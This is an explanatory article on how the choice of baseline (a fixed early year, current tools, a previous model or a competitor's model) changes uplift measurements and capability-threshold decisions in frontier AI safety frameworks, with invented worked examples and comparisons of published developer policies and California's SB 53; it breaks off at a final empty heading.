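# Choosing the baseline for measuring capability uplift in frontier AI safety thresholds

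## Uplift, marginal risk and the possible baselines

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with only a baseline set of tools and information. In AI safety, the word usually refers to the ability to cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, estimate uplift to decide how heavily to protect a model before releasing it. The estimate depends on the baseline as much as on the model. A model that gives good laboratory advice adds a lot if the baseline is a search engine and a library, but very little if the baseline includes last year's model and that model gives nearly the same advice. Developers have chosen different baselines, some have used more than one, and researchers disagree about which is right.

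### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers set out how they will make these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that defines capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model. They include refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, access limits and security for the model's weights (the parameters that would let a thief run a copy). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies, lists twelve of them, nine with capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report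 2026* finds that most policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and that they define their thresholds differently.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the procedure as an if-then rule with two tests. (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Evaluators first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company deployed it without additional safeguards. If it does, the company asks whether its proposed safeguards reduce the risk enough for release or further training. Each test can use a baseline, and the two baselines can differ. For example, a company may compare the model without additional safeguards to the resources available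 in a past year, then consider what its competitors have released when deciding how much protection to add.

Older industries with dangerous products tend to set limits on risk directly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers lack the accident records behind figures like these, so they use capability as a stand-in for risk. The Forum presents this as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and track risk better than training compute, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

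Some thresholds specify a level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and several are of this kind, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software with no human help. Other entries, from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, instead specify an increase in ability by requiring "uplift" of some size.

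The case for measuring the increase in risk is that people built chemical weapons and broke into computer networks long before language models existed. A model that only explains what a search engine also turns up can reach a given capability level without adding to the risk. For this reason, the Forum lists "heightened marginal risk" first among the features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a threshold should usually refer to the increase when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to creating a new one, such as a rogue AI system. OpenAI's two tiers, which METR reproduces, make roughly the same distinction. The High tier covers significant increases in existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical tier covers new routes with no ready precedent.

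### What uplift measures

Put as a formula, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

*uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline resources) − P(success with the baseline resources alone)*

Both probabilities refer to the same actor attempting the same harmful task with the same time and budget. The difference between them has no definite value until all four are fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 novice in 100 would complete a dangerous laboratory protocol with the baseline resources and 11 in 100 would complete it with the model as well, an uplift of 10 percentage points. For trained biologists, the figures might be 80 and 83 in 100, an uplift of 3 points from the same model. If the novices had five years, many of them would learn the technique without the model, and the uplift would shrink. It would also be zero over a single weekend if, as is perhaps likely,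 nobody succeeded either way. A larger budget has a similar effect to more time, because a person who can hire a specialist needs the model less.

The choice of task matters because help with one step may not carry over to the whole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief of May 2025, cautions that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on volunteers who did laboratory work with AI help, concludes that the concept of uplift becomes clearer once researchers describe an actor with motives and resources. For example, it suggests that for a low-skilled person acting alone who wants to cause a public disturbance, uplift might mean being able to complete the protocol with limited, suboptimal reagents and no new equipment.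 Uplift can also be negative. In the same study, the AI gave some volunteers false information about their laboratory equipment, which caused substantial confusion.

An uplift study is an experiment that estimates the difference. Some participants attempt the task with the model, and a control group, which represents the baseline, attempts it without. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives "2023 level online resources" as an example of what a control group may use, and warns that simulating the right baseline accurately may not be straightforward.

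Organizations use "uplift" more loosely than the formula does. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND count any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute reserves "uplift studies" for tests of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for changes in model performance from one version to the next. This last usage implicitly changes the baseline. Developers also set the limit at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum concedes that in practice each company has to judge for itself what those words require. Two companies could therefore agree on the baseline and the measured uplift but disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

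### Marginal risk and total risk

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with the model and the chosen baseline. Total risk, also called absolute risk, is the whole level of risk, with no baseline subtracted. The link to uplift is easiest to see in a simple case, where the expected harm from one kind of attack is

*expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds*

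If the model changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, marginal risk is the number of attempts times the uplift in that chance times the harm from each success. Real models might also prompt more people to try, or lead them to a deadlier agent. An uplift study of a fixed task would miss the marginal risk this adds.

Marginal risk should still be expressed as an absolute quantity, not a percentage. Koessler and her co-authors illustrate this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

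*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the usual reason for preferring the difference to the total, which is that the difference is easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability. A comparison can still be informative when the absolute numbers are uncertain. For example, researchers can measure the difference in success rates between two groups of novices in a laboratory even if nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are.

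Laboratory studies measure uplift on a task. Converting that uplift into marginal risk requires estimates of the number of attempts and the harm from each, which were the hard quantities to begin with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every parameter of a scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and only then estimates what the models add. It notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, so marginal risk cannot be calculated by subtraction in those cases.

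### The candidate baselines

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for frontier AI: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) add a fifth, everything available at the time of release. They call it a "post-AI" baseline and contrast it with a "pre-AI" baseline that leaves out modern AI systems. Plainer names for these two are "current baseline" and "fixed early baseline", respectively.

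| Baseline | What stands on the other side of the comparison | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | People doing the same task | When people's skills change, or when they start using AI |
| The world at an earlier date (fixed early baseline) | The tools and information of, say, 2021 or 2023 | Only if the developer rewrites its policy |
| Everything available at release (current baseline) | All present tools and information, including other AI models | Whenever anyone releases something more useful |
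| The developer's previous model | The version that users already have | With each of the developer's own releases |
| A competitor's model | A rival's model, with whatever safeguards it has | When the rival releases a model or changes its safeguards |

These baselines do not all measure the same thing. A comparison with human performance tests the model against a person, whereas uplift is the difference between how a person performs with the model and without it. A model could fall well short of an expert and still help a novice a great deal. Comparison with a previous model is easy and exact, since the evaluator can run the same tests on both versions. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this comparison measures only the progress from one version to the next, not the progress made before that.

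A baseline fixed at an early date can also include AI, even if it is called "pre-AI". Capable chatbots were on public sale in 2023, so "2023-level resources" include AI unless the comparison's designer removes it.

The current baseline is itself ambiguous, as Koessler and her co-authors noted in 2024, because "current AI systems" could mean only competitors' models or also the developer's own. If its own models count, a developer reduces the measured uplift of its next model by releasing the present one. Koessler and her co-authors also asked whether the estimate should allow for models that competitors are expected to release. They warned that if it did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so.

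### What published thresholds compare against

Developers have not settled on one baseline. In its May 2025 brief, the Forum observed that some members' biological thresholds used the online resources of a fixed year, such as 2023 for Anthropic and 2021 for OpenAI, while others, such as Amazon's and Meta's, used whatever public research and tools were currently available. The Forum saw merit in both approaches. It said a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost", in which general resources improve, each new model seems to add no more than the last, and a dangerous growth in absolute capability goes unnoticed. But a fixed year may prove too inflexible to last, because the surrounding risks change over time.

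The Forum's company-by-company survey a month later showed that one policy can combine the two practices. Anthropic compared the unprotected model with a 2023 baseline, but allowed itself to reconsider the safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. (The survey uses "marginal risk assessment" only for comparisons with the present ecosystem. In the more common usage, which Williams and colleagues share, a comparison with 2023 also measures marginal risk.) The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from harmonised practice. Its *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no later title devoted to the question.

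*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the field differently, stating that most frameworks assess new models against the current state of the art. For biological thresholds that looks overstated, given Anthropic's and OpenAI's baseline years and the "baseline without generative AI" that METR quotes from Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. Among the cyber thresholds in the Forum's January 2026 table, only Amazon's specifies a baseline, which is other publicly available research or tools. Alaga and Chen also found developers inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use, so in many cases an outsider cannot tell from the threshold alone what a finding of "no significant uplift" means.

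### Four positions

Supporters of a fixed early baseline want developers to keep comparing new models with the tools available at a past date, so that the spread of AI does not hide the growth of dangerous capability. Supporters of a current baseline think a release decision should depend on what the release adds to what an attacker can already use. A third group would let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, because they think keeping the safeguards would protect nobody. A fourth group would limit total risk, or at least have developers report against both an early and a current baseline, so that readers can see how much risk has accumulated.

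Much of the disagreement is about facts. An early baseline is of little use if researchers can no longer find people working without AI or recreate those conditions. The arguments for using current tools or competitors' models as the baseline depend on the assumption that an attacker who is refused by one model would use another. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model would help them most or can switch to it easily. If small increases in risk add up across many releases, a series of decisions that each looked harmless could lead to a level of risk that no developer would have accepted in one step.

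## How the baseline changes a safety determination

In an invented example, a novice using the tools of 2021 succeeds at a certain harmful task 5% of the time. Five AI models then appear one after another, raising the novice's success rate to 9%, 14%, 20%, 27% and finally 35%. A developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises the success rate 10 percentage points above the baseline. For simplicity, none of the models has safeguards yet, and each is the most useful tool in the world until the next one appears, so the current baseline for each model is the model before it.

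| Tools (invented figures) | Success rate | Rise since 2021 | Rise over the preceding row | Ratio to the preceding row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 5% | | | |
| Model 1 | 9% | +4 points | +4 points | 1.80 |
| Model 2 | 14% | +9 points | +5 points | 1.56 |
| Model 3 | 20% | +15 points | +6 points | 1.43 |
| Model 4 | 27% | +22 points | +7 points | 1.35 |
| Model 5 | 35% | +30 points | +8 points | 1.30 |

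Model 3 crosses the threshold when the baseline is 2021, with a rise of 15 points. No model crosses it when each is compared with the preceding model, because the largest rise between models is 8 points. This is true even though a novice with Model 5 is seven times as likely to succeed as a novice in 2021.

Both sets of figures are correct. Releasing Model 4 adds 7 points to what a novice could do the day before, and novices have gained 22 points since 2021. A company can use the first figure to judge what its own release changes, while the second is more useful for judging how much more dangerous novices have become.

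The date of a fixed baseline also matters. If the framework's baseline year came just after Model 1, the starting point would be 9% and Model 3 would still cross the threshold, but by only one point. If it came after Model 2, the starting point would be 14% and Model 4 would be the first to cross. OpenAI's baseline year for biology is 2021 and Anthropic's is 2023, so their determinations could differ in this way.

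### Why the small steps add up

The successive increases have to add up to the total, because every figure between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

*(9 − 5) + (14 − 9) + (20 − 14) + (27 − 20) + (35 − 27) = 35 − 5 = 30*

The 9s cancel, then the 14s, and so on. The same happens with any number of models and any pattern of growth, so moving the baseline after each release divides the total uplift into portions without reducing it. A limit of 10 points per release doesn't stop the total from growing until the novice reaches 100%. Ten releases adding 9 points each would take the novice from 5% to 95%, and none of them would need stronger safeguards.

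The result would be the same if five companies had released one model each, since each could truthfully report adding 8 points or less. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". Small permitted increases in pollution can accumulate in the same way.

A developer could compensate with a stricter limit for each release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that a threshold should be lower when it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. It cites American rocket launches, for which regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the permitted total about the same. But the regulators knew that there were three hazards, whereas an AI developer does not know how many models it and its rivals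 will release. If it would accept a total rise of 10 points and expected five releases, it would have to set the limit at 2 points, and every model in the example would cross it.

Small steps are also harder to measure. An uplift study that compares Model 3 with Model 2 must detect the difference between 20% and 14%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, this takes about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. Comparing Model 3 with 2021 tools would take only about 70 in each group, because the difference is 15 points. If a company compared Model 3 with Model 2 using 70 people in each group, it would probably find no significant uplift. It could plausibly get the same result for each of the five models, although their increases total 30 points.

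### Release frequency

Suppose the company never releases Model 3 and goes straight from Model 2 to Model 4. The success rate rises 13 points, from 14% to 27%, so Model 4 crosses the threshold even against the current baseline. If the company does release Model 3, the rise is split into steps of 6 and 7 points, and neither model crosses the threshold. Novices end up with the same model in both cases, but the framework requires stronger safeguards for it only in the first. Against the 2021 baseline, Model 4 adds 22 points whether or not the company releases Model 3.

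If the success rate grows by 1 point a month, a company that releases a model every year adds 12 points each time and always crosses the threshold. A company that releases every six months adds 6 points each time and never crosses it, even though both companies add 36 points over three years.

A company could deliberately split a release to stay under the limit, but ordinary competition might have the same effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning allow the company to develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". OpenAI responded by adopting evaluations that can keep up with the faster pace, along with periodic deeper checks. Because its biological threshold uses 2021 tools as the baseline, more frequent releases do not shrink the measured uplift. A company with a current baseline could get some of the same protection by counting all the uplift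 added over the past year, although growth of 9 points a year would still never cross the limit.

### Differences and ratios

A framework could instead define its threshold as a ratio, and require stronger safeguards when a model multiplies the baseline success rate by at least 1.5. Against the current baseline, Models 1 and 2 cross this threshold, with ratios of 1.80 and 1.56, even though their increases of 4 and 5 points are the smallest of the five. Models 3, 4 and 5 add 6, 7 and 8 points but do not cross it.

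This happens because the baseline is in the denominator and keeps growing. From a baseline of 5%, a model needs to add only 2.5 points to cross the threshold. From 27%, it needs to add 13.5 points, and once the baseline passes 67%, no model can cross because success rates can't exceed 100%. With 2021 as the baseline, the same ratio is instead too easy to exceed. Any success rate above 7.5% crosses the threshold, including that of Model 1, which adds just 4 points.

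Successive ratios multiply, whereas successive differences add. The five ratios in the table multiply to 7, the total increase since 2021 (35 ÷ 5). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparisons with other available models can be useful but objects to relying on them alone. It warns that with more models coming out each year, using existing ones as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". Whether the growth is exponential depends on the type of limit. A ratio limit permits exponential growth, at least while success rates are low, because each release can multiply the previous one's success rate. A limit of 10 points permits only linear growth if the number of releases per year is steady, though the total increase could still be large. It would permit exponential growth if the number of releases grew exponentially.

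Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advise stating increases in absolute terms, which addresses the problem with ratios. The example here is similar to their comparison of heart attacks with shark attacks. In relative terms, Model 1 raises the success rate by 80% and Model 5 by 30%, but Model 1 produces 4 more successes per 100 attempts and Model 5 produces 8 more.

Which group a model helps most can also depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how future AI systems might affect people with different levels of training. In his scenario, the most highly trained group becomes about twice as likely to succeed at the laboratory work, and the least trained group about ten times as likely. The most highly trained group still gains far more in percentage points, because the least trained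 group's initial chance of success is close to zero.

### From success rates to expected harm

A difference in percentage points has to be multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm from each success to give the marginal risk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices make 10 attempts a year and that each success does $200 million of damage. With 2021 tools, the expected damage is 10 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $100 million a year. Model 3 raises it to $400 million and Model 5 to $700 million. Each percentage point adds $20 million a year, so the 10-point threshold means a limit of $200 million. The successive models add $80 million, $100 million, $120 million, $140 million and $160 million. Each increase is below the limit, but they total $600 million.

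A second task might be attempted only once a decade but do $200 billion of damage when it succeeds. Each percentage point of uplift on this task adds $200 million a year in expected damage, as much as 10 points on the first. A developer that used the same 10-point threshold for both would be tolerating ten times as much added harm from the second. The heart-attack comparison therefore applies to percentage points too. Although they measure success in absolute terms, the same increase can add far more harm on one task than on another.

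This calculation also assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If Model 5 doubled the number of attempts to 20 a year, the expected damage would be 20 × 0.35 × $200 million, or $1.4 billion a year. The increase since 2021 would then be $1.3 billion instead of $600 million.

Righetti does this kind of conversion for biological attacks by individuals or very small groups, and his scenario allows for more attempts. He supposes that AI systems enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to do the laboratory work, and also help attackers with planning. He estimates that without further safeguards, expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000. The 90% range for the second figure is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000. In the median estimates of the experts and forecasters who reviewed his work, deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000.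 So people who agree on both the baseline and the measured uplift can still differ considerably about the marginal risk.

### What attackers can obtain

So far, every attacker has had full use of every model. Suppose instead that the company releases Model 3 with safeguards strong enough to make it no more useful to an attacker than Model 2, which is still available. Novice attackers therefore remain at 14%, whereas Model 3 without safeguards would bring them to 20%. The company then considers Model 4, which would bring them to 27% without safeguards.

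| Model 4 (invented figures) | Compared with Model 3's full capability (20%) | Compared with what attackers can obtain (14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards (27%) | +7 points | +13 points |
| With safeguards that hold attackers to 16% | −4 points | +2 points |

In the table, Model 4 adds 7 points to the full capability of Model 3, which is under the threshold, but 13 points to what attackers can obtain, which is over it. The second comparison is the right one for marginal risk, because Model 3's safeguards have kept attackers from obtaining the other 6 points. With its own safeguards, Model 4 would still give attackers 2 more points. If the company compared the protected Model 4 with the unprotected Model 3, it would find an uplift of −4 points and might wrongly conclude that the release made the world safer.

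*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a formula for uplift. It defines uplift as the risk with a protected AI assistant minus the risk with no assistant deployed. It also estimates the risk with an unprotected assistant as a step in the calculation, because it treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who gets past them receives the same help as from the unprotected model, only later. For instance, a novice who could reach a 20% chance of success in 60 days with the unprotected Model 3 might need another 60 days to evade its safeguards. The average success rate falls because many attackers would give up before day 120.

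What attackers can obtain may also change without a new release. If someone published a reliable way around Model 3's safeguards, attackers would go from 14% to 20%, and Model 4 would then add 7 points instead of 13. If the baseline is current conditions, a failure of safeguards on one model therefore makes the next model look safer. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a failure with example parameters, and the simulated risk passes the developer's limit after about three months. They therefore propose that developers keep testing safeguards after release and update the risk estimate. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by FAR.AI, similarly supports testing models both with and without safeguards, because only the test without them shows how much risk there would be if they failed.

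Even an accurate score for the most useful available model could understate what attackers can obtain. Williams and colleagues point out that models may have complementary strengths, so an attacker who uses two together could do better than with either alone. The baseline would then be higher than any single model's score. A new model's own score could also understate what it adds, if it supplies what the others lack.

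### After the threshold

A fixed early baseline avoids most of these problems, but once one model crosses the threshold, every more capable model will too. Measured against a 2021 baseline, Models 3, 4 and 5 all cross it, so the threshold no longer distinguishes a model that brings novices to 20% from one that brings them to 35% or 90%.

This matters because the safeguards for Model 3 might not be good enough for every later model. Suppose they block 80% of the uplift since 2021. Attackers would then gain 3 of the 15 points of uplift from Model 3 and 6 of the 30 from Model 5. If a later model would bring novices to 65% without safeguards, a rise of 60 points, attackers would gain 12 points despite the safeguards, which is more than the threshold allows for a model with no safeguards.

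Adding a higher threshold does not necessarily separate models that have passed the first one. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the High threshold when it gives novices meaningful help, relative to 2021 tools, in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can do all the engineering work itself once someone connects it to equipment. Because the Critical threshold describes a different kind of ability and sets no amount of additional help to novices, a series of models could each help novices more than the last and all remain in the High tier. OpenAI also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, so any distinction between such models has to come from its judgement of the safeguards.

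In the example, the company could add thresholds at 20 and 30 points above the 2021 baseline, which Models 4 and 5 would cross in turn. Or it could move the baseline only when a model crosses the threshold. Model 3 would cross it when measured against the 2021 baseline of 5%, and the baseline would then become 20%. Model 4 would be 7 points above the new baseline and stay under the threshold, but Model 5 would be 15 points above it and cross again. Small gains over any number of releases would therefore add up until they triggered a new decision. The company would still have to decide in advance which additional safeguards the second crossing requires.

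## The case for a fixed early baseline

A fixed early baseline counts everything that AI models have added to attackers' abilities since a chosen date, whoever released the models. Its supporters favor it because a capability threshold is meant to show when models have become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The danger depends on how much more attackers can do in total, even if the newest model added little.

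In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also circulated as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), Alaga and Chen warn that if developers shift towards current baselines, each new model can look incrementally safe while the combined risk from all AI development becomes unacceptable. This can happen even if every company correctly reports what its own release adds. Their first recommendation is that developers make clear which baseline they use, and they do not go as far as asking every developer to use an early one.

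### Gains that no company reports

In the example of the five models, the reported increases added up to the total because the models appeared one at a time. Competing companies often release similar models at about the same time, and then the reported increases can add up to much less than the total. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month, each of which brings a novice from 5% to 27% with no safeguards. If each company compares its model with the other two, it finds an uplift of zero. This is correct, since withdrawing any one of the models would change nothing, but none of the three assessments includes the 22 points that novices have gained. Against a 2021 baseline, each company would find an uplift of 22 points.

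A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a less extreme case. It imagines three developers trying to build superintelligence, with figures that correspond to an 80% chance of success for each developer and a 90% chance of catastrophe if any of them succeeds. The total chance of catastrophe is then 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. But each developer could regard itself as the third, and if all three did, their reported contributions would add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total. Compared with a world with no developers, any one of them alone would add 72 points. The probabilities are illustrative, and the commenter points out that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination.

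An early baseline has the opposite fault if used to divide responsibility among companies. The three companies with equally capable models would each report 22 points, for a total of 66, although novices gained only 22. This matters little for a threshold, because a company can decide whether a model of that ability needs protection without knowing its share of the responsibility.

### A starting point that releases cannot move

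A current baseline includes the developer's own earlier releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to this particularly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It argues that a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its previous one, and calls the practice a "slippery slope". Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, even one released by mistake would raise the baseline permanently. A 2021 baseline excludes later releases, so a developer that released something too dangerous last year could not use it to make its next model's uplift look smaller.

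Anthropic's original safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), makes a similar argument about rivals. A note in the policy excludes other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and adds that the catastrophic risk from other models does not make the same risk from Anthropic's models acceptable.

Measuring uplift against an early baseline such as 2021 also avoids errors from misjudging rivals' models. To use a current baseline, a developer has to estimate how much the best available models help, and it may know little about those it did not build. Williams and colleagues point out that public reports on a model can be incomplete, rely on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate its performance. If a developer overestimates a rival's model, its own model will seem to add less than it does.

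A fixed baseline also makes results from different years easier to compare. If a company finds an uplift of 15 points one year and 30 the next, both relative to 2021, readers can tell that the uplift has doubled, provided the task, the participants and the time allowed stayed the same. If it reports 6 points and then 8, each relative to the best model of the day, readers would also need to know what those models could do. The company would still have to define how much uplift counts as "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company it covers below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify, and stating a baseline year would make one part of that definition verifiable.

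### OpenAI's baselines of 2021 and 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses dates in several places. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a baseline of "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. A model has to add more to reach this threshold, because the imagined novice without it has full use of every tool from that year. The Critical threshold has no date.

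The year 2021 also appears in OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track. One of the five criteria is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. The words "currently" and "existing" suggest present-day tools, and 2021 appears only as an example of a date. But the criterion excludes frontier AI, so other frontier models don't count as existing tools. If they did, a danger would stop being net new as soon as one model made it possible, and OpenAI could stop tracking it even though it had become real.

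OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against a 2024 baseline. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is for generational improvements, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

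A fixed date is especially useful here because the company is measuring its own staff, who already work with its latest models. Suppose each new model makes researchers 20% faster than they were with the one before. After four new models, they would be about twice as fast (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07), but comparing each model with the previous one would show only a 20% gain each time.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no baseline year. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. On one reading, a bottleneck that an earlier model has removed no longer exists, so a later model with the same ability would not cross the threshold. OpenAI probably did not intend this reading, since the examples describe levels of ability that a model either has or lacks, but a baseline year would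 rule it out.

Researchers can use a baseline without AI even in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for scenarios from phishing to ransomware attacks on small firms, and calculates how much risk AI adds if all the attackers use it fully.

### Anthropic's changing baseline

Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, measured the risk of catastrophic misuse against a "non-LLM baseline", meaning the help available from sources such as search engines and textbooks. This baseline could change over time, but it could not include help from other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could later reduce a model's safeguards if dangerous information became more widely available, or if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

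Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this with a date. To decide whether a model significantly helps people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic would compare what they could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". The comparison assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no initial specialised expertise. In a note, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and says it wants to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to understand how much risk the current generations of models are creating.

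The new wording made the date clearer, but it was less clear about whether the baseline included language models. It no longer explicitly excluded them, and several were available online in 2023. Anthropic kept the comparison and the note in version 2.2, of May 2025. That version also had a higher threshold, with no baseline year, for models that substantially help state weapons programmes.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then removed 2023 from the threshold for known types of weapon. That threshold still covered models that "significantly help" people with basic training, but it did not specify a baseline for comparison. By version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic had added 2023 to the threshold for novel weapons but had not restored it for known ones.

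| Anthropic's policy | Known weapons, people with basic training | Novel weapons or expert teams | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | Search engines and textbooks, no other advanced AI | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Online resources of 2023 | No separate threshold | Pace of progress from 2018 to early 2024 |
| May 2025 (2.2) | Online resources of 2023 | No baseline year | Pace of progress from 2018 to early 2024 |
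| February 2026 (3.0) | No baseline year | No baseline year | Pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| July 2026 (3.4) | No baseline year | Best AI models of 2023 | Pace of progress without significant help from AI |

A fixed baseline date can keep a threshold applicable to later models, as the 2026 threshold for novel weapons shows. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a note, "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without the note, the threshold could apply to the first model that can replace the specialist but to no later ones, because a team without a later model would use the first one instead.

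The missing baseline date may matter less for now when measuring uplift to people with basic training. Anthropic has committed to maintain or improve the protections it already uses against this danger, so it does not need to find significant uplift again for each new model. The date would matter if the company later argued that a model no longer helped significantly because so many other models offered the same help.

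Until version 3.0, the AI research threshold applied when a year brought as much progress as two years at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that average as a 35-fold annual increase in effective training compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, so the threshold was an increase of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. Version 3.4 instead requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant contributions from AI and the pace it would expect without them. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration. This baseline excludes AI's contribution without depending on a particular year.

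The company that chose a fixed baseline can still change it, even though new releases don't affect it. But under the 2024 policy, the company at least promised to publish any policy changes before they took effect and to record them in a changelog. New releases could move a current baseline a long way without any change to the policy's text.

### California's exclusion for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, contains a baseline without AI. The law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk leaves out information that a model provides if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. (A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose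 AI model trained on broad data.)

If a model repeats a procedure from a public textbook, the resulting danger does not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. This exclusion does not apply if the only other public source is another developer's chatbot, so developers cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to one another's models.

This baseline has no date, so it moves when someone publishes a new paper or manual, much like Anthropic's baseline of September 2023. Its boundary could become hard to draw. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though the information came from one. Also, the exclusion covers only information. A model can help in ways that a textbook with the same facts does not, such as by diagnosing a novice's failed experiment or carrying out part of an attack.

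The exclusion does not set the baseline for developers' own thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions, including SB 53's, to separate compliance documents.

### Objections to a fixed date

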